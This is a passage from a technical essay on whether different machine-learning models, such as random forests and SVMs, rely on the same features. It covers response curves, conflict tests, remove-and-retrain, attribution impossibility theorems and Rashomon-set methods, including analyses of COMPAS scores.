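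If the analyst has explained both models in the same way, agreement shows that the choice between these two model types hardly affects the ranking on these data. That is useful to the biologist picking genes for an experiment. Similarly, *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models* (2021) combines the explanations of many image networks by voting and treats the result as the features the networks share.

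*Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* treats features whose ranks are consistent across models as robust and the others as dependent on the choice of model. Solution concentration ranked first in all its models, so a quirk of one model type is unlikely to explain that top rank. But the models were all trained on the same 96 experiments, so their agreement cannot show whether the ranking would hold in another laboratory.

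Agreement is stronger evidence when the models would probably have disagreed if the conclusion were false. A forest and boosted trees both split on thresholds, so they share many weaknesses and may agree for that reason. A forest and a linear SVM share fewer weaknesses. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), six models predicted house prices in California, and the errors of every pair were positively correlated. The correlations were strong among a forest, XGBoost and an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature. They were also strong among two neural networks and a linear regression. On small photographs, the errors of the forest and XGBoost were again highly correlated with each other, but only weakly correlated with those of networks designed for images.

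Some of the correlation between the models' errors on house prices comes from noise in the prices. An error is the outcome minus the prediction, so any noise in the outcome enters the errors of every model. Two models that predicted everything except the noise would have perfectly correlated errors. The same problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of language models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data as one possible cause, but two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have an error correlation of 1 even if they shared no training data.

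*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Two models did this more often if they shared a developer or architecture, or if they were more accurate. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from different companies may therefore be less independent than they look.

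Comparing different types of model guards against the weaknesses of any single type, but not against flaws in the data they share. Agreement between a random forest and an SVM trained on data from different hospitals would be better evidence for a conclusion about patients than agreement between two models of any type trained on data from one hospital.

### Changing one feature in both models

The simplest direct test compares the models' outputs row by row. The analyst shuffles one column, such as age, and gives both models the same altered rows. Leaving out rows where the value stayed the same, the analyst records how much each model's predicted probability changed for each row, then correlates the two lists of changes.

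In the first example above, the changes are exact opposites, so their correlation is −1 even though the importance scores are identical. The test also distinguishes the two models that combine late payments and high debt differently. Changing late payments changes the first model's predictions only for applicants with high debt, and the second model's only for applicants without it. No applicant's prediction changes in both models, and the correlation is 0.

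A correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes, so the analyst should also report the average absolute difference between the two models' changes. The analyst should compare both numbers with the usual baseline from pairs of forests and pairs of SVMs. Repeating the test with several shuffles shows how much the result depends on the particular shuffle.

### Comparing response curves

A response curve shows how a model's output changes as one feature takes different values. A partial dependence curve averages the output over all rows, while an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows it for one row.

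Averaging over applicants can hide differences between two models. For example, if two models use late payments and high debt as inputs, the partial dependence curve for late payments can rise by 0.5 in both, while the ICE curves show that the rise comes entirely from applicants with high debt in one model and entirely from applicants without it in the other. To compare a forest and an SVM, the analyst can plot both models' ICE curves for the same applicants and measure the average gap between them. If only the shape of the curves matters, the analyst can first subtract each curve's mean.

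The ends of these curves may describe combinations of feature values that never occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, suggest marking the part of each ICE curve that is realistic given the row's other features. They warn against averaging only the marked parts, because different rows would then contribute to different parts of the average, and an effect of x2 could look like an effect of x1.

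Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid large changes altogether. The analyst divides the feature's range into narrow bins and, for the rows in each bin, calculates

average of f(upper edge, other features) − f(lower edge, other features)

Adding up these averages from left to right gives the curve. With the two thermometers, moving x1 across a bin 0.1 degrees wide changes f = x1 by 0.1 degrees and leaves g = x2 unchanged. ALE therefore distinguishes these models using almost realistic inputs. But narrow bins make the curve noisier, especially for a forest, whose output changes in jumps.

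### Conflict tests

When two features are substitutes, the analyst can build inputs on which they support opposite predictions and count how often each model follows each feature. Suppose salary and credit limit are substitutes. The analyst picks a low-risk and a high-risk value for each, so that both features are equally informative on their own. For each of 100 applicants, the analyst makes three versions: one with both values low-risk, one with both high-risk, and one with a conflict. Half of the conflicts combine a low-risk salary with a high-risk credit limit, and half do the reverse. A model follows salary if its output for the conflict is closer to its output for the version in which both values have the salary's risk level.

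| Feature that the output follows | Forest | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 95 | 55 |
| Credit limit | 5 | 45 |

The models follow different features on between 40 and 50 of the 100 applicants. The forest clearly favors salary. The SVM's count is compatible with no overall preference, since a fair coin tossed 100 times gives 55 or more heads about 18% of the time. The SVM could give the two features similar weight for everyone, or it could follow salary for some groups and credit limit for others. Counts by group would help distinguish these possibilities. If a model's outputs for the two versions without a conflict are nearly equal, it relies on neither feature for that applicant, and the analyst should count the case separately.

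A conflict test measures which feature dominates when two disagree, not how much the model ordinarily depends on each. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes this distinction for image models. A model that weights salary at 0.51 and credit limit at 0.49 would follow salary in every balanced conflict, and so would a model that ignores credit limit. A count of 95 therefore does not mean that the forest relies on salary 19 times as much as on credit limit.

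The best-known conflict test, from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either object, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9%, 31.2% and 17.2% for three image networks. Many researchers concluded that such networks mainly use texture.

Later work found several flaws in the test. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that the images seemed to contain far more texture than shape, partly because texture also filled the background. As the researchers made the background texture more visible, one network's preference for texture rose in proportion.

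Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the ratio hides how often a model recognizes either object. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same ratio as one that scores 80% and 20%. The original test also considered only a short list of classes. With that list, the networks that Kim and colleagues tested named the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 30%, on average. With all classes allowed, they named the shape in 4% and the texture in 21%. Changing only the scoring rule therefore lowers the share of shape answers, calculated from these averages, from 40% to 16%.

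In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt local shape. People kept 76% after the same shuffling, and a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%. The standard network therefore relied more on local shape than the conflict test had suggested. But shuffling also creates false edges, so some of the drop may come from how strange the images looked.

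### Planting a known signal

An analyst can check the whole comparison on data with a known answer. One way is to keep the real features but generate the outcome from a formula, with about as much noise as in the real data. The analyst then trains both models, computes the scores and compares them as usual.

Hooker and Mentch did this with ten simulated features. The first five, x1 to x5, had a coefficient of 1 in the formula, and x9 had 1.2. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly in random forests, neural networks and linear models. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked these two above x3, x4 and x5 in both the forests and the neural networks, and often above x9. Only the linear models kept the right order. Two very different types of model therefore agreed on a ranking that was wrong about the data.

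To explain this, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended on x1 alone and trained forests on it. For common combinations of x1 and x2, the forests' outputs depended almost entirely on x1. In the empty corners, where one feature was high and the other low, the outputs also depended on x2. Shuffling moves many rows into those corners. As with Ewald and colleagues' linear model, the scores described the fitted function correctly but not the process behind the data.

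The analyst can also test whether the comparison detects a difference by planting one. The forest can be trained on data in which random noise replaces credit limit, and the SVM on data in which noise replaces salary. The analyst then runs both models on the same test rows, with both real columns. If the comparison still shows them relying on the same features, it is not sensitive enough.

### Removing a feature and retraining

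Another common test is to delete a feature and retrain the model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applies this test to images in a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the network from scratch and measures the loss of accuracy. The original network was not trained on images with missing pixels, so without retraining, its accuracy could drop because the images are unfamiliar rather than because information was lost.

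Retraining solves this problem, but the second model can learn to use whatever remains, so the score shows whether the data contain a substitute for what was removed, not what the original model used. The score is zero for a feature with a perfect substitute, even if the original model relied on that feature entirely. The ROAR paper notes that the retrained model is not the one that produced the explanation, and that another feature may carry the same information. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) also warns that conclusions from the retrained model might not hold for the original.

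Hooker and Mentch's formulas for linear regression show how large the effect can be. Suppose two features each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and one of them has coefficient b. Shuffling that feature raises the squared error by about 2b², but removing it and retraining raises the error by only 0.19b², because the other feature makes up for most of the loss. On real bike rental data, temperature ranked high in a forest when they shuffled it without retraining, but low when they retrained after shuffling. Columns such as month and season probably carried much of the same information.

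This also makes the test a poor way to compare two models. If a forest and an SVM both predict about as well as the data allow, with and without the feature, removing it will raise their errors by about the same amount, so they will agree in this test even if one originally used x1 and the other x2.

The test is better suited to learning about the data. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for studying DNA and RNA sequences, refits its model without each feature in turn and then without each group of correlated features. With the thermometers, removing either column has no effect, but removing both raises the squared error from 0 to 1. Deleting whole columns also avoids a problem that *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes for images, where the pattern of missing pixels can itself reveal the class, so the retrained network learns from that pattern.

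### When altered inputs are unrealistic

As discussed earlier, any test that changes inputs without retraining may create inputs unlike anything in the training data. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model uses sex and pregnancy as inputs, and shuffling produces pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished school before they were born. A model's output for such people depends on how it extrapolates, and it was not trained to extrapolate well.

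One reply is that the test is meant to be "true to the model" rather than to the data, as Chen and colleagues put it. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that such a test takes the model out of the setting where people use it, which makes the model's effect on real populations harder to judge.

Another response is to make the inputs more realistic. Borgonovo and colleagues first use each feature's ranks to convert it to a normal scale. To shuffle a feature, they predict it from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors among the rows, add them back to the predictions and convert the result to the original units. If the converted features follow a joint normal distribution, the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones. They also propose importance scores based on accumulated local effects (ALE), which require only small changes to feature values.

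Realistic inputs can hide differences between models that use different substitutes, as the conditional shuffle did with the thermometers. Hooker and Mentch also note that a local method, which makes only small changes to the inputs, will show no effect if a model's output jumps at a threshold far from all the real rows.

To find out whether two models rely on the same substitute, the analyst has to separate the features, even if that produces unusual inputs. A sensible compromise is to report each test twice, once for all the altered rows and once for only those about as close to a training row as real test rows are. If the forest and the SVM differ only on the rows far from the training data, the difference matters only if such inputs could occur.

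### What importance scores cannot guarantee

Mathematical results show that the problem extends beyond a few odd examples. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

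Their main theorem concerns someone who sees only a feature's score and must decide which of two ways the output responds to small changes in that feature, such as rising or falling. For flexible model classes such as neural networks, no rule based on the score can guarantee better results than a coin flip. For any such rule, the lowest chance of a right answer among the rising models and the lowest chance among the falling models add up to at most 1, and a coin flip already reaches 1.

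Suppose two models predict risk from age alone, and the background consists of a 30-year-old, whose risk both models put at 0.1, and a 60-year-old, whose risk both put at 0.3. Both models also give a 45-year-old a risk of 0.3, so in each the SHAP value for age is 0.3 minus the background average of 0.2, or 0.1. But at 46, one model's prediction rises to 0.35 and the other's falls to 0.25. The SHAP value at 45 doesn't reflect this difference, because it depends only on the prediction at 45 and the predictions for the background.

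The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether a feature's score could predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. LIME and two methods based on the gradient (the output's slope) did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images.

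The experiment on direction was a rather harsh test of SHAP. Its rule was that the output would rise if the SHAP value was above some cut-off, but even in a linear model the SHAP value is the weight times the feature's difference from its average. A positive weight therefore gives a negative value to anyone below average, so the rule would do little better than chance even on a model that SHAP describes perfectly. The result is a good reason not to read a SHAP value as a slope, but it is weaker evidence that SHAP fails at what it is designed to do, which is to compare a prediction with a background.

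Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly at many nearby inputs. They prove that this works if the output cannot change faster than a known rate. In one of their examples with ten features, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect more than 90% of the models that respond. The guarantee does not cover a forest, because its output jumps at cut-offs, but those cut-offs are all known. For a single feature of one applicant, the analyst can therefore get an exact answer by checking the forest's output between every pair of neighboring cut-offs.

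*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a newer theorem about rankings. If equally good models rank two correlated features in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same across models must either tie the two features or be wrong about some of the models. The proof is computer-checked, and the paper also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. If retraining reverses the order of two close substitutes half the time, a forest and an SVM will agree on that order half the time by luck. Agreement about the order of close substitutes is therefore almost worthless as evidence.

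Someone can also build a model to give a misleading explanation. SHAP and LIME query a model on artificial inputs, so a model can discriminate against real applicants but use a harmless feature on the artificial inputs, and the explanation then points to that feature. Rawal and colleagues recreated such models for data on credit and crime. Each model decided by sex or race on real rows, but SHAP or LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first. Two models with the same harmless-looking explanation could therefore treat real people very differently.

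Rawal and colleagues propose a check called AXE that uses only real rows. It tests how well an explanation's highest-ranked features predict the model's output, using the most similar rows in the data. In ten tests, explanations that named the protected feature scored between 0.96 and 1, while those that named the irrelevant one scored between 0.68 and 0.77. Two older checks, which alter the inputs, failed in half of the cases. But because AXE never separates features that always occur together, it cannot tell substitutes apart. For the model f = x1, an explanation that named only the second thermometer would get a perfect score.

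## From two models to all models that predict well

A forest and an SVM are only two of a huge number of models that might fit the same data about equally well. With just ten yes-or-no features, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible decision trees of depth four (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024, *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*). Most of these trees predict badly, but thousands may predict well. An analyst who compares the models returned by two programs is comparing an arbitrary selection, and adding three more programs would not make it less arbitrary.

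Retraining doesn't solve this, because an algorithm tends to return the same kind of model each time. Random forests usually spread weight over features that can substitute for one another, so even a hundred forests might not reveal that a model using only one of those features predicts just as well. Some researchers therefore study all the models that predict well and look for statements that are true of every one.

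### The Rashomon set

Fisher and colleagues define the Rashomon set as

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε}

F is a class of models, such as all linear models, and L(f) is the expected error of model f. The reference model f_ref is usually the best model in the class, but it can be a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart. The margin ε is either a fixed amount or a percentage of the reference model's error. Nobody knows the expected errors exactly, so analysts use errors measured on a sample.

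For a linear regression with squared error, the models that predict well fill an ellipsoid around the best one, if each model is a point whose coordinates are its coefficients. The set is harder to describe for other model types. *VAR* (2025) notes that researchers can now list every good model for decision trees and generalized additive models, but can only draw incomplete samples for rule lists and neural networks.

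### The lowest and highest reliance

For each model, Fisher and colleagues compute permutation importance as a ratio, dividing the error after shuffling by the original error. They call this ratio model reliance, although it concerns the model's accuracy, not its output. They then find the lowest and highest ratios in the Rashomon set and call this range model class reliance.

If the lowest ratio is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature. If the highest is close to 1, no good model gets much of its accuracy from the feature, so an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. Often the lowest is near 1 and the highest is far above it, so some good models rely on the feature and others barely rely on it.

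A small example shows how this works. Suppose y = 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + noise, where x1, x2 and the noise each have variance 1, the noise is independent of the features, and x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9. The class contains all models of the form b1x1 + b2x2. The best one has a squared error of 1, and any other model adds

(b1 − 0.5)² + (b2 − 0.5)² + 1.8(b1 − 0.5)(b2 − 0.5)

The model that uses x1 alone therefore has an error of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 1.05.

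| Model | Error | Ratio for x1 | Ratio for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.75x1 + 0.25x2 | 1.0125 | 2.07 | 1.14 |
| x1 | 1.05 | 2.81 | 1.00 |

With a margin of 1.25%, the range for each feature is 1.14 to 2.07, so every good linear model needs both features. With a margin of 5%, the range is 1.00 to 2.81, and neither feature is necessary. The data are the same in both cases, so a claim that all good models need a feature is incomplete without the margin.

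Fisher and colleagues also let x1 stand for a group of features. If the analyst shuffles x1 and x2 together, the range at the 5% margin is 2.39 to 3.22. Every good model relies on at least one of the two, which the separate ranges do not show.

### An analysis of COMPAS scores

Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending whose formula is a trade secret. They used records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their models predicted each person's COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the person reoffended. The class was a set of kernel regressions, which, like kernel SVMs, make a prediction for a new row based on its similarity to known rows. The margin was about 10% of the error.

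| Features shuffled together | Ratio in the reference model | Range over good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior convictions and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

At least one good model can predict the scores without race or sex, and shuffling these two features never raises a good model's error by more than 56%. We couldn't have learned this from the reference model alone, because its ratio of 1.09 doesn't limit the ratios of other good models. The two ranges don't overlap, so every good model depends more on age, prior convictions and the charge than on race and sex. The 95% intervals overlap slightly, so this last result is less certain than it appears from the ranges.

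Applying the result to COMPAS itself requires assuming that some good model in the class depends on these features as much as COMPAS does. Fisher and colleagues also warn that prior convictions can act as a proxy for race where arrest rates differ between groups. A low ratio for race therefore doesn't show that the tool treats racial groups alike.

### How one feature's importance trades off against another's

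In the two-feature example, the range at the 5% margin is 1.00 to 2.81 for both features. Every good model needs at least one of the two features, but the ranges alone don't show this. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2019) preserve this information by keeping each model's scores together. Each good model becomes a point with one coordinate per feature, and the cloud is the set of these points.

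In the example, the cloud stretches from (2.81, 1.00) through (1.50, 1.50) to (1.00, 2.81), with no point near (1.00, 1.00). A downward slope like this means the features are substitutes, since models that rely less on one rely more on the other. An upward slope would mean that one feature matters only when the other does too. With many features, Dong and Rudin plot two at a time.

Dong and Rudin illustrate the use of such a cloud with a dispute about COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica had found a linear model of COMPAS scores that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS must depend on race or on proxies for it. Dong and Rudin object that another model might fit the scores equally well without race. A cloud could show, for instance, that race matters only in models that make little use of age and prior convictions. It can also help an analyst choose a model that doesn't use race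 or sex, if there is one that predicts almost as well as the best model.

For linear regression, the cloud can be calculated from the variances of the features and outcome and the correlations among them. For logistic regression, Dong and Rudin draw random coefficients around the best ones, discard those that predict too badly, and fit an ellipsoid to the rest. They repeat this until the ellipsoid stops changing. For trees with yes-or-no features, they take the best tree and reverse its predictions for one group of rows with identical features at a time, starting with the group where this adds the fewest mistakes. They stop when the error exceeds the margin.

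These clouds use permutation importance. *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (Ning, Ong and colleagues, 2021) uses SHAP values instead, again for good models of a single type.

### Adding resamples of the data

A Rashomon set can change a lot when the data change a little. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 resamples with replacement from one simulated dataset of 124 rows and found the good decision trees for each. The number of good trees ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. Across the good trees for one resample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, which suggests that a tree can predict well without using it. For another resample, the same feature's importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that all the good trees rely on it.

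Their solution combines the good models from all the resamples. For feature j and any value k, the Rashomon importance distribution is

RID(k) = average over resamples of (good models in which j scores at most k) / (all good models)

Each resample has equal weight, however many good models it has, so a tree that is good in many resamples counts for more than one that is good in only a few. RID works with any importance score that has a limited range, including SHAP. Donnelly and colleagues prove that 738 resamples are enough to estimate RID at a given k to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. This guarantee covers only the error from using a limited number of resamples, not the possibility that the original dataset was unusual.

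They used the method to look for genes linked to high levels of HIV RNA in infected cells, with 100 features and 14,614 cells. The gene LINC00486 ranked highest, with importance above zero in 78.4% of good trees, averaged over the resamples. No earlier study had linked it to HIV. But in 96.2% of resamples, its importance range included zero.

Most good trees use this gene, which is a reasonable basis for choosing it for an experiment. But nearly every resample also had good trees that gained nothing from it, so the figures don't support Donnelly and colleagues' claim that RID provides strong evidence that good models need the gene. The 78.4% is a share of trees, not the probability that the gene affects HIV. If many good trees are near copies of each other, they raise the share without adding much evidence.

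### Rankings that every good model shares

Another way to combine models is to average their SHAP values and rank the features by the result. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, give an example where this misleads. They trained five neural networks on simulated data in which x1 and x2 play the same role, then explained a prediction for a row where both had the same value. The average SHAP value was 4.65 for x2 and 3.90 for x1, although the two features should have tied.

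Four of the five networks ranked x2 above x1, and the other ranked x1 above x2. That network was the second most accurate, so there was no good reason to discard its ranking. Laberge and colleagues therefore keep only the statements on which all good models agree. All five networks ranked both x1 and x2 above x3, so those two statements are kept, and x1 and x2 are left unranked relative to each other. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided.

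The full method covers the whole Rashomon set and takes three steps for each row:

1. Check that all good models put the prediction on the same side of the average prediction.
2. Keep only the features whose scores have the same sign in every good model.
3. Rank one feature above another if its score is at least as large, ignoring signs, in every good model.

Comparing the range of each feature's scores across models would miss some of this agreement. Suppose one model scores two features 0.30 and 0.20, and another scores them 0.15 and 0.10. The ranges overlap, but both models rank the same feature first. Requiring every model to agree also prevents contradictory rankings. With a majority vote, feature A could rank above B, B above C, and C above A.

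The method is cautious because it makes a statement only if it holds for every good model. In a test on the prices of 1,446 houses, the cheapest house had no garage, and the best additive model lowered its predicted price for this reason. Some good models gave the garage feature the opposite sign, so the partial order left it out. The good models' predictions for this house, which sold for $52,000, ranged from about $40,000 to $83,000.

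A larger margin admits more models and can only reduce the number of statements. Laberge and colleagues plot the share of possible statements that remain at each margin, then choose a margin where the curve bends, so that a slightly larger one would not overturn many of the statements. This choice is sensible, but an analyst who tries several margins should still publish the whole curve, since it shows how much the conclusions depend on the margin.

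### Why a result for one model type doesn't carry over to another

Suppose the risk of default rises as a borrower's age gets further from 45, and ages are spread evenly around 45. The table has one column for age and another for its distance from 45. Every good linear model relies on the distance column and doesn't gain much from age. A forest can predict just as well from age alone. The lowest ratio for distance is therefore well above 1 for linear models, but about 1 for forests.

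An analyst can still combine ranges from different types, as long as the same limit on error applies to all of them. The combined range of ratios for forests and SVMs runs from the smaller of their two minimums to the larger of their two maximums. If both minimums are well above 1, every good model of either type relies on the feature. This is a much stronger result than finding that one forest and one SVM both rank it first.

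Unfortunately, none of these methods gives an exact range for a kernel SVM.

| Method | What it gives | Model types |
|---|---|---|
| Model class reliance | Lowest and highest importance of a feature or group | Linear and kernel regression, and random forests in later work |
| Variable importance cloud | Each good model's scores for all features | Linear and logistic regression, decision trees |
| Rashomon importance distribution | Share of good models at each level of importance, averaged over resamples | Decision trees, linear and generalized linear models |
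| Partial order | Rankings that all good models share, for one prediction | Additive regression, kernel ridge regression, random forests |

Partial orders are the closest fit for comparing a forest with an SVM, because they can be computed for forests and for kernel ridge regression, a close relative of the kernel SVM. An analyst could compute a partial order for each model type, using the same error limit and SHAP settings, and keep the statements that appear in both.

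### Sampling good models of several types

Recent work has begun to treat the type of model as one more setting to vary. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) draws 8,000 random combinations of settings for each type of model. It covers single trees, boosted trees, neural networks, SVMs with linear and radial kernels, and penalized linear models, but not random forests. A model counts as good if its error is within 5% of the lowest error among models of all types.

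Training every candidate would be slow, so their algorithm uses the errors of the candidates already trained to predict those of the rest. It then trains the candidate that should most reduce uncertainty about which ones belong in the set. On average across nine datasets, it identified the good models better than random search or a search for the single best model did.

Ewald and colleagues compared these mixed sets with Rashomon sets containing only small decision trees. On data about defendants assessed with COMPAS, the mixed set contained every model type, including 178 boosted models, 66 neural networks and 33 single trees. They scaled permutation importance so that each model's top feature had a value of 1. The importance of one yes-or-no feature about prior convictions was near 0 or near 1 in most of the small trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in most models in the mixed set.

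On the breast cancer and car datasets, no tree-based model predicted well enough to enter the mixed set. A range computed for trees on those datasets would describe models that predict poorly compared with the alternatives. Ewald and colleagues did not test different margins, but they expect that a very small one would often leave only one type of model in the set.

The number of models of each type should not be read as evidence for that type. The set contains the good models that the search happened to train, so the count of 178 boosted models partly reflects which models the search tried. A plain average over the set would mostly describe boosted trees, so it is better to report the scores separately for each type. Ewald and colleagues also fitted each combination of settings to one training set, so their results leave out the variation between resamples.

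A sample of good models can prove only some kinds of claim. If one good model doesn't use a feature, the feature is not necessary. But even if all 300 models in a sample use it, a good model outside the sample might not. A range computed from a sample is therefore likely to be too narrow, and a partial order may include rankings that don't hold across the full set.

Li and colleagues instead sample models by taking any trained model, placing an extra layer in front of it that alters the inputs, and keeping the alterations that still give good predictions. The same procedure works for a forest and an SVM. But every model found this way contains the original model, so the sample may miss good models that work differently.

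The easiest way to get varied models is to use software that trains many types automatically. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) builds Rashomon sets from two such programs, AutoGluon and H2O. Its charts have gaps for some of H2O's combined models because H2O doesn't provide importance scores for them. An analyst can fill these gaps by computing permutation importance.

The limit on error has to be the same for all types of model. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict a car's actions from traffic scenes, and reported significant disagreement between explanations. They kept all 100 of their boosted models and 32 of 116 graph neural networks, but judged each model against the best of its own type. The networks they kept may therefore predict worse than the boosted models, which makes differences between the two types' explanations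 harder to interpret.

### Whether pooling brings scores closer to the truth

Donnelly and colleagues tested RID on four kinds of simulated data, where they knew which features affected the outcome. RID separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. Three importance scores for ordinary random forests did too, when the researchers took each score's median over 500 resamples. Variable importance clouds also succeeded without resampling, using the median over the good trees for the original dataset. Either resampling or pooling good models was therefore enough on its own for this task.

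RID was better than the competing methods at estimating how important each feature was. The interval for each feature came from one dataset and was checked against the feature's importance in the true formula on 500 new datasets. The RID intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. Each competing method in this test almost always missed it for at least one feature.

Fisher and colleagues found a similar but limited advantage. They simulated increasingly curved outcomes and estimated each feature's importance using only linear models. With moderate curvature, intervals based on model class reliance still contained the true importance at least 95% of the time, while intervals from retraining a single model began to fail. However, the model class reliance intervals were usually two to four times as wide. With stronger curvature both methods failed, mainly because no good linear model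 depended on the features to the right degree. Larger samples generally made the failures worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

Li and colleagues also report that a set of models can come closer to the known importance scores than a single model does. Combining models seems to help when at least some of the good ones use the features much as the true process does, but it cannot correct an error they all share. For example, Hooker and Mentch's forests and neural networks both ranked two correlated features too high. Averaging their scores, or keeping only the rankings common to both, would have preserved the error.
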